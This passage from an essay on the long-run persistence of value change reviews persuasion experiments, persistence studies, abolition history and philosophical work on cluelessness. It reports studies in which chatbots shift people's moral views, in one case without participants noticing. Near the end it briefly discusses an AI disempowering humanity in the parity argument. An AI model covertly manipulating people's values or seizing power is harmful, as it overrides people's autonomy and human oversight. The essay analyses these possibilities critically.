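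The best figures on how changed opinions fade come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders, who included world champion debaters, could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion by 12.9 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the humans moved it by 7.3 points more. After a median of ten months, 1.9 points of the AI effect and 0.4 points of the human effect remained. AI systems also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later the researchers could detect no effect on donations.

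Losing 85 per cent of an effect in ten months is far faster than losing 5 per cent a year, the worst case in the earlier table of lock-in dates. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 0.3 of a point would be left after ten more months and practically nothing after five years. But the last 1.9 points may come from people who changed their minds for good, in which case fading will slow down or stop. Two measurements aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, and Tarsney's argument about uncertain rates shows how much depends on the possibility of slower fading.

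Some evidence suggests that when a change in attitudes fades, most of the loss comes early. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers had 1,104 Democrats talk for five minutes either to a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy or to one that discussed cats and dogs. The political chat made Democrats warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had gone a week later. About 0.15 of a standard deviation remained, and the remaining effect was strongest among the most extreme partisans. It could last for years or disappear within a month. Similarly, election campaigns that contact voters long before the vote often persuade them, but the effect decays before election day.

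These experiments concern opinions about policies and groups, which are not quite the same as moral values. Two studies from 2026 come closer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, participants talked to a chatbot designed to reason either from moral rules (deontology) or from the best overall consequences (utilitarianism). Each chatbot moved people towards its own way of reasoning. The shift towards rules later shrank but did not disappear, while the shift towards consequences showed no significant decline. The second result is based on only about 64 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

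Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or a more lenient judgment. On a nine-point scale, the stricter arguments raised the average rating from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. The lenient arguments lowered the average from 7.5 to 7.1, and it was 7.0 two weeks later. The changes had not faded by then, although their apparent growth after the conversation was not statistically significant.

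The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the next time even without persuasion, which would produce the same pattern. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but only 26 people received the stricter arguments, so a larger replication would help. If the result holds, it also supports the doubt about whether such efforts do good or harm, because the same technique moved people in both directions. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they seem not to have noticed the attempt to persuade them.

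### Classes about eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses between a class on the ethics of eating meat and one on charitable giving. Students in the meat group read a ten-page argument against factory farming, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film. The researchers then looked at students' campus card purchases from before and after the class, which are harder to fake than survey answers. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect on purchases, while Singer and Cokelet had predicted a substantial one.

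Singer and Cokelet were right. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The researchers saw no sign that the effect faded over several weeks. However, they had purchase records for only 495 students, and when they gave students a $10 voucher for one restaurant, 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat. The reading on charity seems to have backfired. It argued that people should give to the poor what they would spend on luxuries, but the students who read it were less inclined to avoid luxuries than those in the meat group.

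*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2023) reports a second experiment with a similar fall in meat purchases, from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases, among the 113 students whose purchases the researchers could trace. The share did not change among 226 students who had not taken the class. The drop was larger among students who had watched film from factory farms, although the film made no difference to their stated opinions. The researchers meant to follow the students for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the campus and ended data collection.

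Evidence from longer periods is mixed. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which 215 economics students heard either about the effects of meat on health and the climate or about inequality. In the group that heard about meat, meat's share of purchases fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. But in other data, covering more than 100,000 meal choices, students who had received information on meat and climate change chose meat 5.6 percentage points less often than students who had not, with no sign of a reversal over three years. Few attempts to change what people eat for moral reasons have been followed for longer.

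A change in behavior can also last after the campaign's effect has disappeared. *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge* describes a French trial in which students who pledged to eat less meat for a month cut their consumption more than students on a waiting list. Three months later, both groups were eating less meat than at the start, by the same amount. Without the waiting-list group, the pledge would have appeared to have a lasting effect. This is a small-scale version of the abolition problem from the first section, and it is why a comparison group matters more than a long follow-up.

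Any single success may also be unrepresentative. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, pooled 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 subjects, all of which measured consumption at least a day after the intervention. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile for cutting down on animal products, so there was little change that could fade later.

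A campaign's largest long-run effect could come from the few people it turns into advocates, which averages may miss. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that Ingrid Newkirk, co-founder of the animal rights group PETA, says she became a vegetarian after reading Singer's *Animal Liberation*. One such reader could have more effect than everyone who ate less meat for a month, and an experiment with a thousand students would probably not include one. When the researchers looked for converts in their own data, they found a broad, moderate reduction and at most one student who seemed to have become a vegetarian. None of these experiments measured whether the people they persuaded went on to persuade others or passed the new values to their children, which they would have to do for the change to outlive them.

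### Traces over centuries

Economists who study persistence ask whether places or peoples with different histories still have different values. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, examined more than 300 German towns where Jews had lived both in the fourteenth century and in the 1920s. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, people in many of these towns blamed the Jews and massacred them. Nearly 600 years later, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in the towns with medieval massacres. Their residents also gave the Nazi party more votes and wrote more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

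Voigtländer and Voth use the massacres as a sign that a town was already antisemitic, not as the cause of its later antisemitism. Their result therefore suggests that a value can last six centuries, but doesn't show that the effects of an event that changes values last that long. It also indicates that how fast values fade depends on circumstances, since the link between the massacres and later antisemitism was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

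In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) combined records of how many people slavers had taken from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries. People from heavily raided groups trusted their relatives, neighbours and local governments less. One explanation is that people learned to be suspicious because kidnappers often got acquaintances and even relatives to betray their victims, and parents passed this suspicion on to their children. Another is that the slave trade ruined institutions, so distrust is still a sensible response to where people live. Nunn and Wantchekon compared people who live in the same place but whose ancestors came from different groups, and concluded that inherited norms explain most of the effect.

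In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested the old hypothesis that plough farming gave men an advantage in the fields, because ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, and left women to work at home. The descendants of societies that used ploughs now hold less equal views about the roles of men and women, and fewer of the women work outside the home. The pattern also appears among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, even though they grew up in the same country and mostly away from plough farming.

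### Spatial noise

These results depend on statistics that treat each town or ethnic group as largely separate evidence, but neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, religion, wealth and much else. If a historical map and a map of modern attitudes both have a dark patch in the north-east, a regression over 300 towns may count one coincidence many times.

To see how often unrelated maps would appear to be linked, Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, ran regressions on pairs of maps filled with random, spatially smooth noise. Economists generally take a *t* statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) of about 2 as evidence of an effect. With realistic amounts of smoothness, a fifth of the regressions gave values beyond 3.8, which should happen about twice in 10,000 tries. A researcher would need a *t* of about 6 to get the 5 per cent error rate that a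 *t* of 2 is supposed to guarantee.

Kelly then took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with noise. In most cases the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well. In a later paper, Kelly (2021) compared historical variables with synthetic noise that had the same spatial structure. The historical variable did substantially better in few of the twenty studies he tested. In other work on 25 studies, he found that simple adjustments for regional trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half, and that studies with elaborate strategies for identifying causes did no better than plain regressions.

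That last finding matters for the African study because Nunn and Wantchekon try to isolate the causal effect of the slave trade by using each group's distance from the coast, since slavers raided nearer groups more. Distance from the coast changes smoothly across the map, so anything else that changes gradually from the coast to the interior could produce the same result. They also found that distance from the coast does not predict trust in parts of the world that had no slave trade, which makes some of the alternatives less likely.

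Voth defended the persistence literature in a 2021 review, *Persistence: Myth and Mystery*. The designs of the three studies also offer some protection against criticism. Voigtländer and Voth compared nearby towns, between which smooth regional differences are small. The immigrants' children in the plough study share a present environment, so that environment cannot explain the difference between them. But their ancestors' countries still cluster on the map, and the families could have brought some other feature of those countries with them, such as religion.

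A test against noise can also be too severe. If a cause spread smoothly across a region, as the plough did, it may look no better than noise even if its effects were real. A study that fails Kelly's test therefore gives little evidence of persistence, but the values may still have persisted. In a later paper, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) propose a new regression procedure with two checks. The first replaces the supposed cause with noise, and the second tests whether the outcome itself could be noise.

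### What six centuries can say about a million years

Even if the German result is entirely correct, it barely helps to distinguish between rates of change that have very different long-run implications. If antisemitism had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disappearing from a town each year, it would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting 600 years. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, the figure would be 99 per cent. Seeing it last 600 years therefore favours the slower rate by less than two to one. Yet in Tarsney's model with space settlement, preventing extinction is about a hundred million times as valuable at the slower rate as at the faster one. Economists cannot improve much on this evidence, because few written records of anyone's values are more than two or three thousand years old.

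The choice of cases can also make changed values seem to last longer than they do. Suppose that a thousand historical shocks each changed the values of some region, and that these changes disappear at a rate of 1 per cent a year. About two or three would still be visible after 600 years. Researchers who look for surprising connections between past and present will tend to find and write about those two or three, and leave out the shocks that had no lasting effect. To estimate how fast changes fade, someone would have to list the shocks without knowing how they turned out, and then count the changes that survived.

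Selection also limits what one can infer from the subject matter of the three studies. All three concern values that most readers will regret, but this may be because economists are more interested in the origins of hatred, mistrust and inequality than in the origins of kindness, rather than because bad values last longer than good ones. None of the three examined a deliberate attempt to change values. The plough, for example, was not invented to keep women at home.

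### Abolition as a test case

The British campaign against the slave trade was deliberate, and advocates of value change cite it more often than any other example. Activists founded a national society in 1787 and collected hundreds of thousands of signatures. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished the slave trade because of economic interests. He held that the sugar colonies were declining after American independence, and that British industrialists had come to see the planters' protected markets as an obstacle. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were as valuable to British trade in 1807 as ever, so Parliament acted against the country's economic interest. Anthis and Paez side with Drescher in *Moral circle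 expansion* (2021), and note that the trade was highly profitable in the years before its abolition. Later defenders of an economic explanation, such as David Ryden, point to a glut of sugar around 1807. A profitable slave trade is compatible with a sugar glut, since merchants can profit from selling slaves while planters who already have too much sugar see less reason to fight for the trade.

The more common view among historians today is that abolition would not have come when it did without the movement, but this leaves open Baumann's question of whether slavery would have ended eventually anyway. Brazil and Cuba kept slavery until the 1880s, long after Britain abolished it, which suggests that industrial progress elsewhere did not end it automatically. But they are poor evidence of what would have happened without the British movement, because the British navy spent decades suppressing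 the slave trade to both. The campaign affected most of the places that might have served as a comparison group.

Two centuries is also a short time for judging whether a value will last. In the 1930s and 1940s, Germany and the Soviet Union subjected millions of people to forced labour, a hundred years after abolition seemed to have settled the question of slavery in Europe. Opposition to slavery recovered, but after a war that might have ended differently.

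The stronger claim about abolition is that it led people to care about other groups. Anthis and Paez describe two steps, in which moral concern for a group helps to end its mistreatment and that success makes further progress easier. On this account, the abolition of slavery might produce more concern for animals centuries later, which would greatly strengthen the case for moral circle expansion (giving moral consideration to beings that had less of it before). Their evidence for the second step is mainly that the same people often supported both abolition and concern for animals. William Wilberforce, who led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, helped to found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued for the abolition of slavery, equality for women and moral consideration for animals.

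A common cause would explain the overlap equally well. Wilberforce's religion and Bentham's utilitarianism each gave a reason to oppose cruelty wherever it occurred, and neither man needed abolition to succeed before he extended his concern to animals. The animal charity was founded in 1824, nine years before Parliament voted to end slavery. Anthis and Paez themselves raise a similar worry, that growing wealth might explain progress in every area.

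Their current figures also make the second step look slow at best. About 87 per cent of American adults believe that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet around 99 per cent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. The share of people who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6 per cent since 1999. A better test would compare regions where anti-slavery movements were strong with similar regions where they were weak, to see which later did more for animals. That would be another persistence study, with all the difficulties Kelly describes.

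European governments later used anti-slavery to justify colonial expansion, a well-documented use that the movement's founders would have had great difficulty predicting. Britain attacked Lagos in 1851, giving the suppression of the slave trade as its reason, and annexed the city ten years later. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, they pledged to help suppress slavery. At a conference in Brussels in 1889–90, they presented colonial administration, roads and garrisons as the means of doing so. King Leopold II of Belgium advertised his rule over the Congo as a crusade against Arab slave traders. His agents then forced villagers to collect rubber, and flogged, mutilated or killed many who brought too little.

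How much blame the abolitionists deserve for the European occupation of Africa depends on what would have happened without their campaign. European states had commercial and military motives for taking African land, and might have taken the same land with a different justification. In that case, anti-slavery changed little besides the justification. But missionaries and humanitarians also lobbied reluctant governments to intervene, and governments found it easier to pay for expeditions that the public thought were freeing slaves. To that extent, the campaign that began in 1787 contributed to the occupation.

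Colonial armies stopped much of the large-scale slave raiding in the interior, but colonial officials then tolerated slavery itself for decades because they feared disorder and needed labour. Britain did not fully abolish slavery in Northern Nigeria until 1936.

Ending the Atlantic slave trade was an enormous good, and a historian can be confident of that without knowing its total effect. To be confident about the total effect, the historian would have to compare what happened with an Africa and a Europe in which the abolition movement had failed, and two centuries of records contain no observation of either. An abolitionist in 1787 who wanted to know the movement's effect on the year 3000 would have needed that comparison and records of most of the next 1,200 years.

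## The philosophical argument that the sign is indeterminate

Historians can see at least some of what abolition led to, but people planning a campaign today can see none of its remote effects. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that much the same is true of almost any act. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) divide his argument into steps. Many important acts, such as killing someone or having a child, change which people will exist later, and so do many trivial ones, as in the earlier example of helping someone across a road. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total, and if the rightness of an act depends on the total, we can hardly ever know whether it is right.

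Lenman applied this to the Holocaust. Hitler's decision to begin it changed who would exist in every later generation, so a consequentialist would have to admit that it is almost impossible to know whether he acted wrongly. Since we do know that he acted wrongly, Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

Other moral theories face this difficulty too, because, as Greaves points out in *Cluelessness*, any plausible theory gives consequences some weight. The case for value interventions depends on consequences more than the case for most acts does. Keeping a promise may be right whatever it leads to, but someone who campaigns only to make the world better in the year 3000 has no other reason to campaign.

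### Matched stories

Greaves agrees with Lenman that we cannot know an act's actual consequences. Random good and bad effects rarely cancel out, though some philosophers have hoped they would. Suppose an act has a million independent remote effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. On average, the total would be about 800 units away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. But the expected total is zero, because any positive total is as likely as a negative total of the same size. Greaves therefore compares acts by their expected value.

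There may not even be a fact about how much total good the alternative to an action would have done. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, imagines someone who helped an old lady across the street but could have gone to the pub. He thinks that if the helper had gone to the pub and someone had then tossed a coin, it is neither true that the coin would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. The same applies to which children people would have conceived, so there is no fact about how good that history would have been. On this view, historians who ask what would have happened to Africa without the abolition movement are asking about a range of possible histories. One remedy Hájek considers is to define the comparison using probabilities, as Greaves does.

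Her argument that such effects cancel in expectation relies on a principle of indifference, which tells us to give equal credence to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and many philosophers agree with him because it can lead to contradictions. If I am about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen, you might say the probability that it is red is one half, because it is either red or not. But you might also list ten colours and give red one tenth. Greaves replies that such puzzles refute only an unrestricted principle. We rely on some version of it when we give heads a probability of one half for a coin we know nothing about, as do medical statisticians when they begin an analysis with no opinion about which treatment works. Elinor Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly holds that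 we cannot defend the principle independently, but that practical reasoning would collapse without it.

The principle applies well to remote effects because, for any story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the kerb does. Greaves concludes that simple cluelessness is harmless.

### Three conditions for complex cluelessness

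Cluelessness is complex when a choice between two acts meets three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the first act's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than the second's.
2. There are also some reasons to think that the second act's would systematically tend to be substantially better than the first's.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

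Greaves counts a consequence as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think that one act makes it more likely than the other does, even if it is very unlikely either way. So we may be able to imagine a consequence that is unforeseeable.

Compared with doing nothing, a campaign to increase concern for animals seems to meet all three conditions. It may recruit people who later shape lasting institutions, and concern for farmed animals may make the public readier to consider other beings, such as artificial minds. But it may also provoke its opponents into organising, or spread a crude idea of animal welfare that later generations entrench. These possibilities are not matched by equally likely effects of doing nothing. Doing nothing could conceivably set off a backlash against animals, but hardly anyone would think this as likely as a backlash against the campaign. The reasons for and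 against the campaign are also hard to weigh against each other, since some come from how movements have grown and others from cases like the use of anti-slavery to justify colonial rule.

The same campaign also involves simple cluelessness. Its volunteers delay traffic on the way to a protest, and the effects of those delays cancel out in expectation, while the effects of a possible backlash don't.

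The third condition is the hardest to meet. A campaign to make people crueller might also do some good by provoking a movement for kindness, so there are reasons on both sides. If it is still clear that the campaign would do harm on balance, the third condition fails and we are not clueless about it. An advocate of compassion can then ask why we can't similarly judge that promoting compassion would do good on balance. A sceptic has to answer either that we are equally clueless about promoting cruelty, which is hard to believe, or that the reasons against promoting compassion are much stronger than the reasons for promoting cruelty. The second answer is reasonable for some campaigns, but the sceptic has to make the case separately for each one.

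Greaves gives another reason to think her conditions may be too broad. When people choose a degree, a job or whether to have children, they often have good reasons on both sides and no standard way to weigh them. Most make a sensible judgment and move on. She concludes that either the deeper unease some people feel about charity is excessive or her conditions do not fully explain it.

John Halstead raised a similar objection in the discussion under Pablo's 2019 post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*. He wrote that if arguments for cluelessness worked, they would apply to his own interests, yet he wasn't going to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. Max Daniel replied that our own future is much easier to predict and correct. Someone who takes a job that turns out badly can quit, but someone who rescues a child who grows up to be a dictator cannot undo the rescue. Value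 interventions resemble the rescue in this respect, especially if a lock-in follows them.

### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The example of the old lady casts doubt on the distinction. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, observes that helping her makes it more likely that in five years you will have befriended her or fallen in love with her son. The probabilities of unforeseeable consequences are therefore not exactly equal, although Greaves's argument requires them to be. Small inequalities matter when the stakes are large. If the long-run effect is 1,000 units, either good or bad, raising the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.501 adds 2 units of expected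 value, which is twice the near-term good in the earlier example.

Friederich responds by loosening the definition. He calls cluelessness simple if we have no reason to think that either act's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than the other's. The old lady case still counts as simple, but the boundary now depends on what counts as substantial. This dispute doesn't help the campaigner, because a value intervention is supposed to have large systematic effects and so counts as complex under either definition. If Yim is right, cluelessness also affects more acts than Greaves thought.

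Friederich also proposes to explain the difference using James Woodward's work on causation. A cause is insensitive if it would still produce its effect under somewhat different circumstances. Flicking a switch, for example, turns on a lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. A cause is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would stop it from producing the effect. Helping the old lady may help cause a child to exist thirty years later, but only because countless other things also happened exactly as they did. Cluelessness is typically simple when the unforeseen effects depend on sensitive connections, and complex when we have reason to expect insensitive ones.

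He admits that the match is imperfect. Suppose Alice has to catch a boat and comes to a fork with no signpost. Her choice of road determines whether she reaches the harbour, and would do so in many circumstances, so the cause is insensitive. Her cluelessness is still simple, because she has no reason to prefer either road.

The distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes connects cluelessness about value interventions with washing out. A campaign that persuades people in many towns and in many years is an insensitive cause of changed opinions, but its effect on the values of the year 3000 may depend on which party wins a close election or which company first builds a powerful AI system. The more the outcome depends on such details, the closer the probabilities of good and harm are likely to be, until the campaign's remote effects cancel in expectation, or wash out, like those of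 helping the old lady. An advocate who wants a long-run effect that does not cancel must hope for an insensitive connection, but then any systematic tendency to do harm matters too. Friederich thinks that serious attempts to improve the long-term future are inherently hard to predict and prone to backfire. He is more optimistic about charity aimed at near-term good, where he thinks treating sensitive and insensitive effects separately can reduce the worry about cluelessness.

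### From one probability to a set

Someone facing complex cluelessness might pick a probability and calculate the expected value. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and thinks it may be correct, but she also explores imprecise credences as an alternative. The earlier example of a campaign with a long-run effect of 1,000 units shows how imprecise credences affect a choice.

Each probability function in the set assigns its own probability *p* that the long-run effect is good, and so gives the campaign a different expected value. As *p* rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the campaign's expected value rises from −99 to 101, while doing nothing has an expected value of 0 on every function.

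Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every function in the set. The campaign is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.4995 and worse when *p* is below it, so neither option is better on every function, and both are permissible.

That result differs from a tie, which any small bonus would break. If the campaign did 50 units of good now instead of 1, its expected value would range from −50 to 150, and both options would still be permissible. The campaign would be better on every function only if it did more than 100 units of good now. Some comparisons remain easy, however, such as choosing the cheaper of two equally good printers for the leaflets. If two versions of the campaign have the same long-run effect but one does an extra unit of good now, that version is better by one unit at every *p*, so maximality rules out the other.

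Maximality also has the strange consequence that it can permit an option that is not best on any function. Suppose a counter-campaign does 1 unit of good now and has exactly the reverse of the campaign's long-run effect. Whatever *p* is, one of the two campaigns is worth at least 1 unit, so doing nothing is never the best option. Maximality still permits doing nothing, because neither campaign is better than nothing on every function. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers a stricter rule that permits only options that are best on at least one function, which would forbid doing nothing here. He also considers a rule that requires choosing the option with the best worst case. That rule would require doing nothing, because its worst case is 0 and each campaign's is −99, but he thinks the rule is too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality.

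Adam Elga's well-known objection applies to maximality when someone makes several choices in a row. One bet pays $15 if a proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Maximality permits someone whose credence in the proposition ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 to decline each bet, and so miss the guaranteed $5. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback. He claims only that every rival rule has drawbacks too, so we cannot rule maximality out and should not rely on conclusions that contradict it.

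Greaves favours a different account from maximality if the unease that people feel about such choices is justified. Maximality seems to put the campaigner in much the same position as a donkey between two equally good bales of hay, which can pick either without regret. Since the campaign is the best option on some functions and not on others, she suggests that it may instead be indeterminate whether running it is permissible, even though the campaigner must either run it or not.

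### Malaria nets and birthday wishes

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice that many donors consider obvious. The Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children, spends about $7,500 per wish on average. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that people who want to do the most good should give to the Against Malaria Foundation instead. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about the total good, has our evidence and follows maximality need not prefer to do so.

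He argues that saving children may increase the population, or may reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and the studies disagree. A larger population could damage the environment, but it could also produce more inventions. Each of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even a slight change could determine which charity has the higher expected value. Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate is that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If the nets raise the risk even minutely more than the wishes do on one function in the set, Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value on that function, and the charities have no determinate ranking. This does not mean that they are equally good, and it is not a reason to choose Make-A-Wish.

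Mogensen expects the same result to hold for the other health charities that GiveWell recommends. He is also sceptical that projects designed to improve the far future would do better, because nobody has good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. He notes that people have seriously tried to shape the future of civilisation only since Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet and Godwin. Value interventions are projects of this kind, so doubts about malaria nets are not a reason to fund value interventions instead.

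The argument depends on the set of reasonable probabilities being wide enough, and Mogensen says he cannot prove that it is. Ignorance of the underlying chances does not always require imprecise credences. Suppose you draw a coin at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. You don't know your coin's bias, but your credence in heads should be exactly one half. Mogensen therefore relies on the intuition that our evidence about the far future is too poor to justify precise credences, and he thinks this intuition is strong enough to put the burden of proof on those who disagree.

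In the campaign example, the sceptic needs only a weak form of this intuition, because the sign is indeterminate if the set includes values of *p* both below and above 0.4995. A range from 0.49 to 0.8 would be enough. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out matters about which we should be especially clueless. Unawareness, which includes being unable to conceive of some relevant outcomes, could widen the set further.

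### A single, fragile probability

Greaves and MacAskill think that no plausible amount of imprecision in our credences would undermine their case for strong longtermism. They doubt that a reasonable set of credence functions would include one on which AI safety work does practically no expected good, though they grant that this is less clear than the same claim about a single credence function. Greaves has also recommended that, when facing complex cluelessness, we choose acts mainly for their expected long-term consequences. Their reply works best where almost everyone agrees on the aim, as with preventing an AI system from killing people. A campaign for particular values needs the stronger claim that no reasonable credence function makes its long-run effect more likely to be bad than good, and the campaigner's own confidence in those values is poor evidence for that claim.

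Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks imprecise credences are the wrong tool. Under maximality, a single function that counts against the campaign is enough to prevent a verdict, however many favour it. Lewis thinks we usually have some idea which probabilities are more reasonable. The chance of rain tomorrow might be 5 per cent or 70 per cent, but these rarely seem equally credible, and he thinks we do better to combine our impressions into one estimate. In the example, someone who gives a weight of two thirds to *p* = 0.55 and one third to 0.45 has a combined probability of about 0.517, which makes the campaign worth about 34 units. With the weights swapped, it would be worth about −32.

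Lewis also worries that people with imprecise credences could never learn. If your set for an unfamiliar coin contains every possible opinion about its bias, some function in the set will still make tails likely on the next toss, however often the coin lands heads. A narrower set avoids this problem as long as every function treats the evidence in the same way. If *p* ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, evidence that is three times as likely if the campaign does good as if it does harm raises the range to 0.71–0.79, where the expected value is always positive. The problem returns if the set includes functions on which such evidence counts for little. Lewis thinks the definition of a reasonable set makes it hard to exclude these functions for claims about the far future, where all evidence is weak.

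He instead distinguishes resilient credences, which further thought is unlikely to change, from fragile ones. Our credence that helping the old lady leads to a dictator rather than preventing one is one half, and more research would not change it. Our credence that a larger population makes extinction more likely is fragile, because few people have examined the many relevant arguments. On this view, it is a mistake to guess quickly about the most important questions while spending years on easier, less important ones.

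The campaign example shows how much such research could be worth. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so the campaign is worth 1 unit, and a study will move *p* to either 0.55 or 0.45 with equal probability. Someone who waits for the study can skip the campaign if *p* falls and run it if *p* rises, in which case it is worth 101 units. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 50.5 units, which makes the study worth 49.5 units, about fifty times the campaign's current value.

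This calculation assumes that a study can move a reasonable person's credence by five points. Research could probably do that if we cared only about whether a campaign causes a backlash within ten years. But nobody has observed a campaign's effects after a thousand years, so researchers would have to rely on theory for most of the chain. If they could find nothing that should move our estimate, the credence would be resilient, and Lewis would have us go with our best guess. Someone who prefers imprecise credences would say that we have no best guess in this case.

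Lewis cites political forecasting as evidence that quick guesses are still worth something. In December 2017 he gave a 10 per cent chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum before 2019 on leaving the EU or the eurozone, without looking into any country's politics. None did, and he reports that both he and the median forecaster beat chance across many such questions. Someone whose set of probabilities extended above one half would not have felt bound to bet, even at even odds, that no country would schedule one. Joanna Burch-Brown makes a related statistical point in *Clues for Consequentialists*, that we can have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. But forecasters find out within months whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback on a question about the long run. Lewis grants this but maintains that the two kinds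 of question differ only in degree.

### The parity argument

Many people who doubt value interventions think it hopeless to predict whether one future civilisation will be better than another, and work on preventing an AI takeover instead. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation. To think the takeover bad in the long run, they must judge that this civilisation would be worse than ours. He sees no strong reason why we could make that judgment but could not have a view on whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

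The argument works against people who think all comparisons between civilisations are equally hopeless. If they are indifferent between civilisations, preventing a takeover by an AI that would build its own civilisation has no long-run value. Preventing human extinction would also lose about three quarters of its value, given MacAskill's estimates of how likely other species or aliens are to replace us. Max Daniel considers himself clueless about most charities but makes an exception for avoiding extinction. To make another exception for avoiding an AI takeover, he needs a view about how good our replacement would be.

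Parity alone does not settle how to resolve the inconsistency. Someone can restore consistency by accepting that we can judge between human futures too, or by giving up the view that an AI takeover would be bad in the long run. The second choice extends cluelessness to one of the main reasons for working on AI safety. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers would not make that choice, but their reluctance would not show that it is wrong.

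One can also consistently hold that some comparisons between futures have a determinate sign and others do not. Suppose your credence that human control would be better than AI control ranges from 0.6 to 0.95, because you have several reasons to think that an AI that seized power would not care about what matters. Your credence that a particular human regime would be better than its rival might range from 0.4 to 0.7. Only the first comparison has a determinate sign, because its whole range is above 0.5, although both comparisons concern a civilisation's values. MacAskill responds to the idea that human futures resemble each other by arguing that they probably vary enormously in value. This raises the stakes of the second comparison, but your credence would still range from below 0.5 to above it.

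Even a confident judgment about civilisations doesn't settle the sign of a campaign. Let *q* be the probability that the values it promotes are better than their rivals, and *r* the probability that it makes them more likely to prevail instead of less. If the two are independent, the long-run effect is good with probability

*p* = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*),

since a campaign for bad values that backfires also does good. With *q* = 0.9 and *r* anywhere from 0.45 to 0.6, *p* ranges from 0.46 to 0.58, and the campaign's expected value from −79 to 161. The parity argument concerns *q*. For someone who is certain that the values are better, *p* equals *r*, and the sign is still indeterminate unless they can also rule out that the campaign is more likely to backfire than to succeed.

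## How moral advocacy could help or harm, link by link

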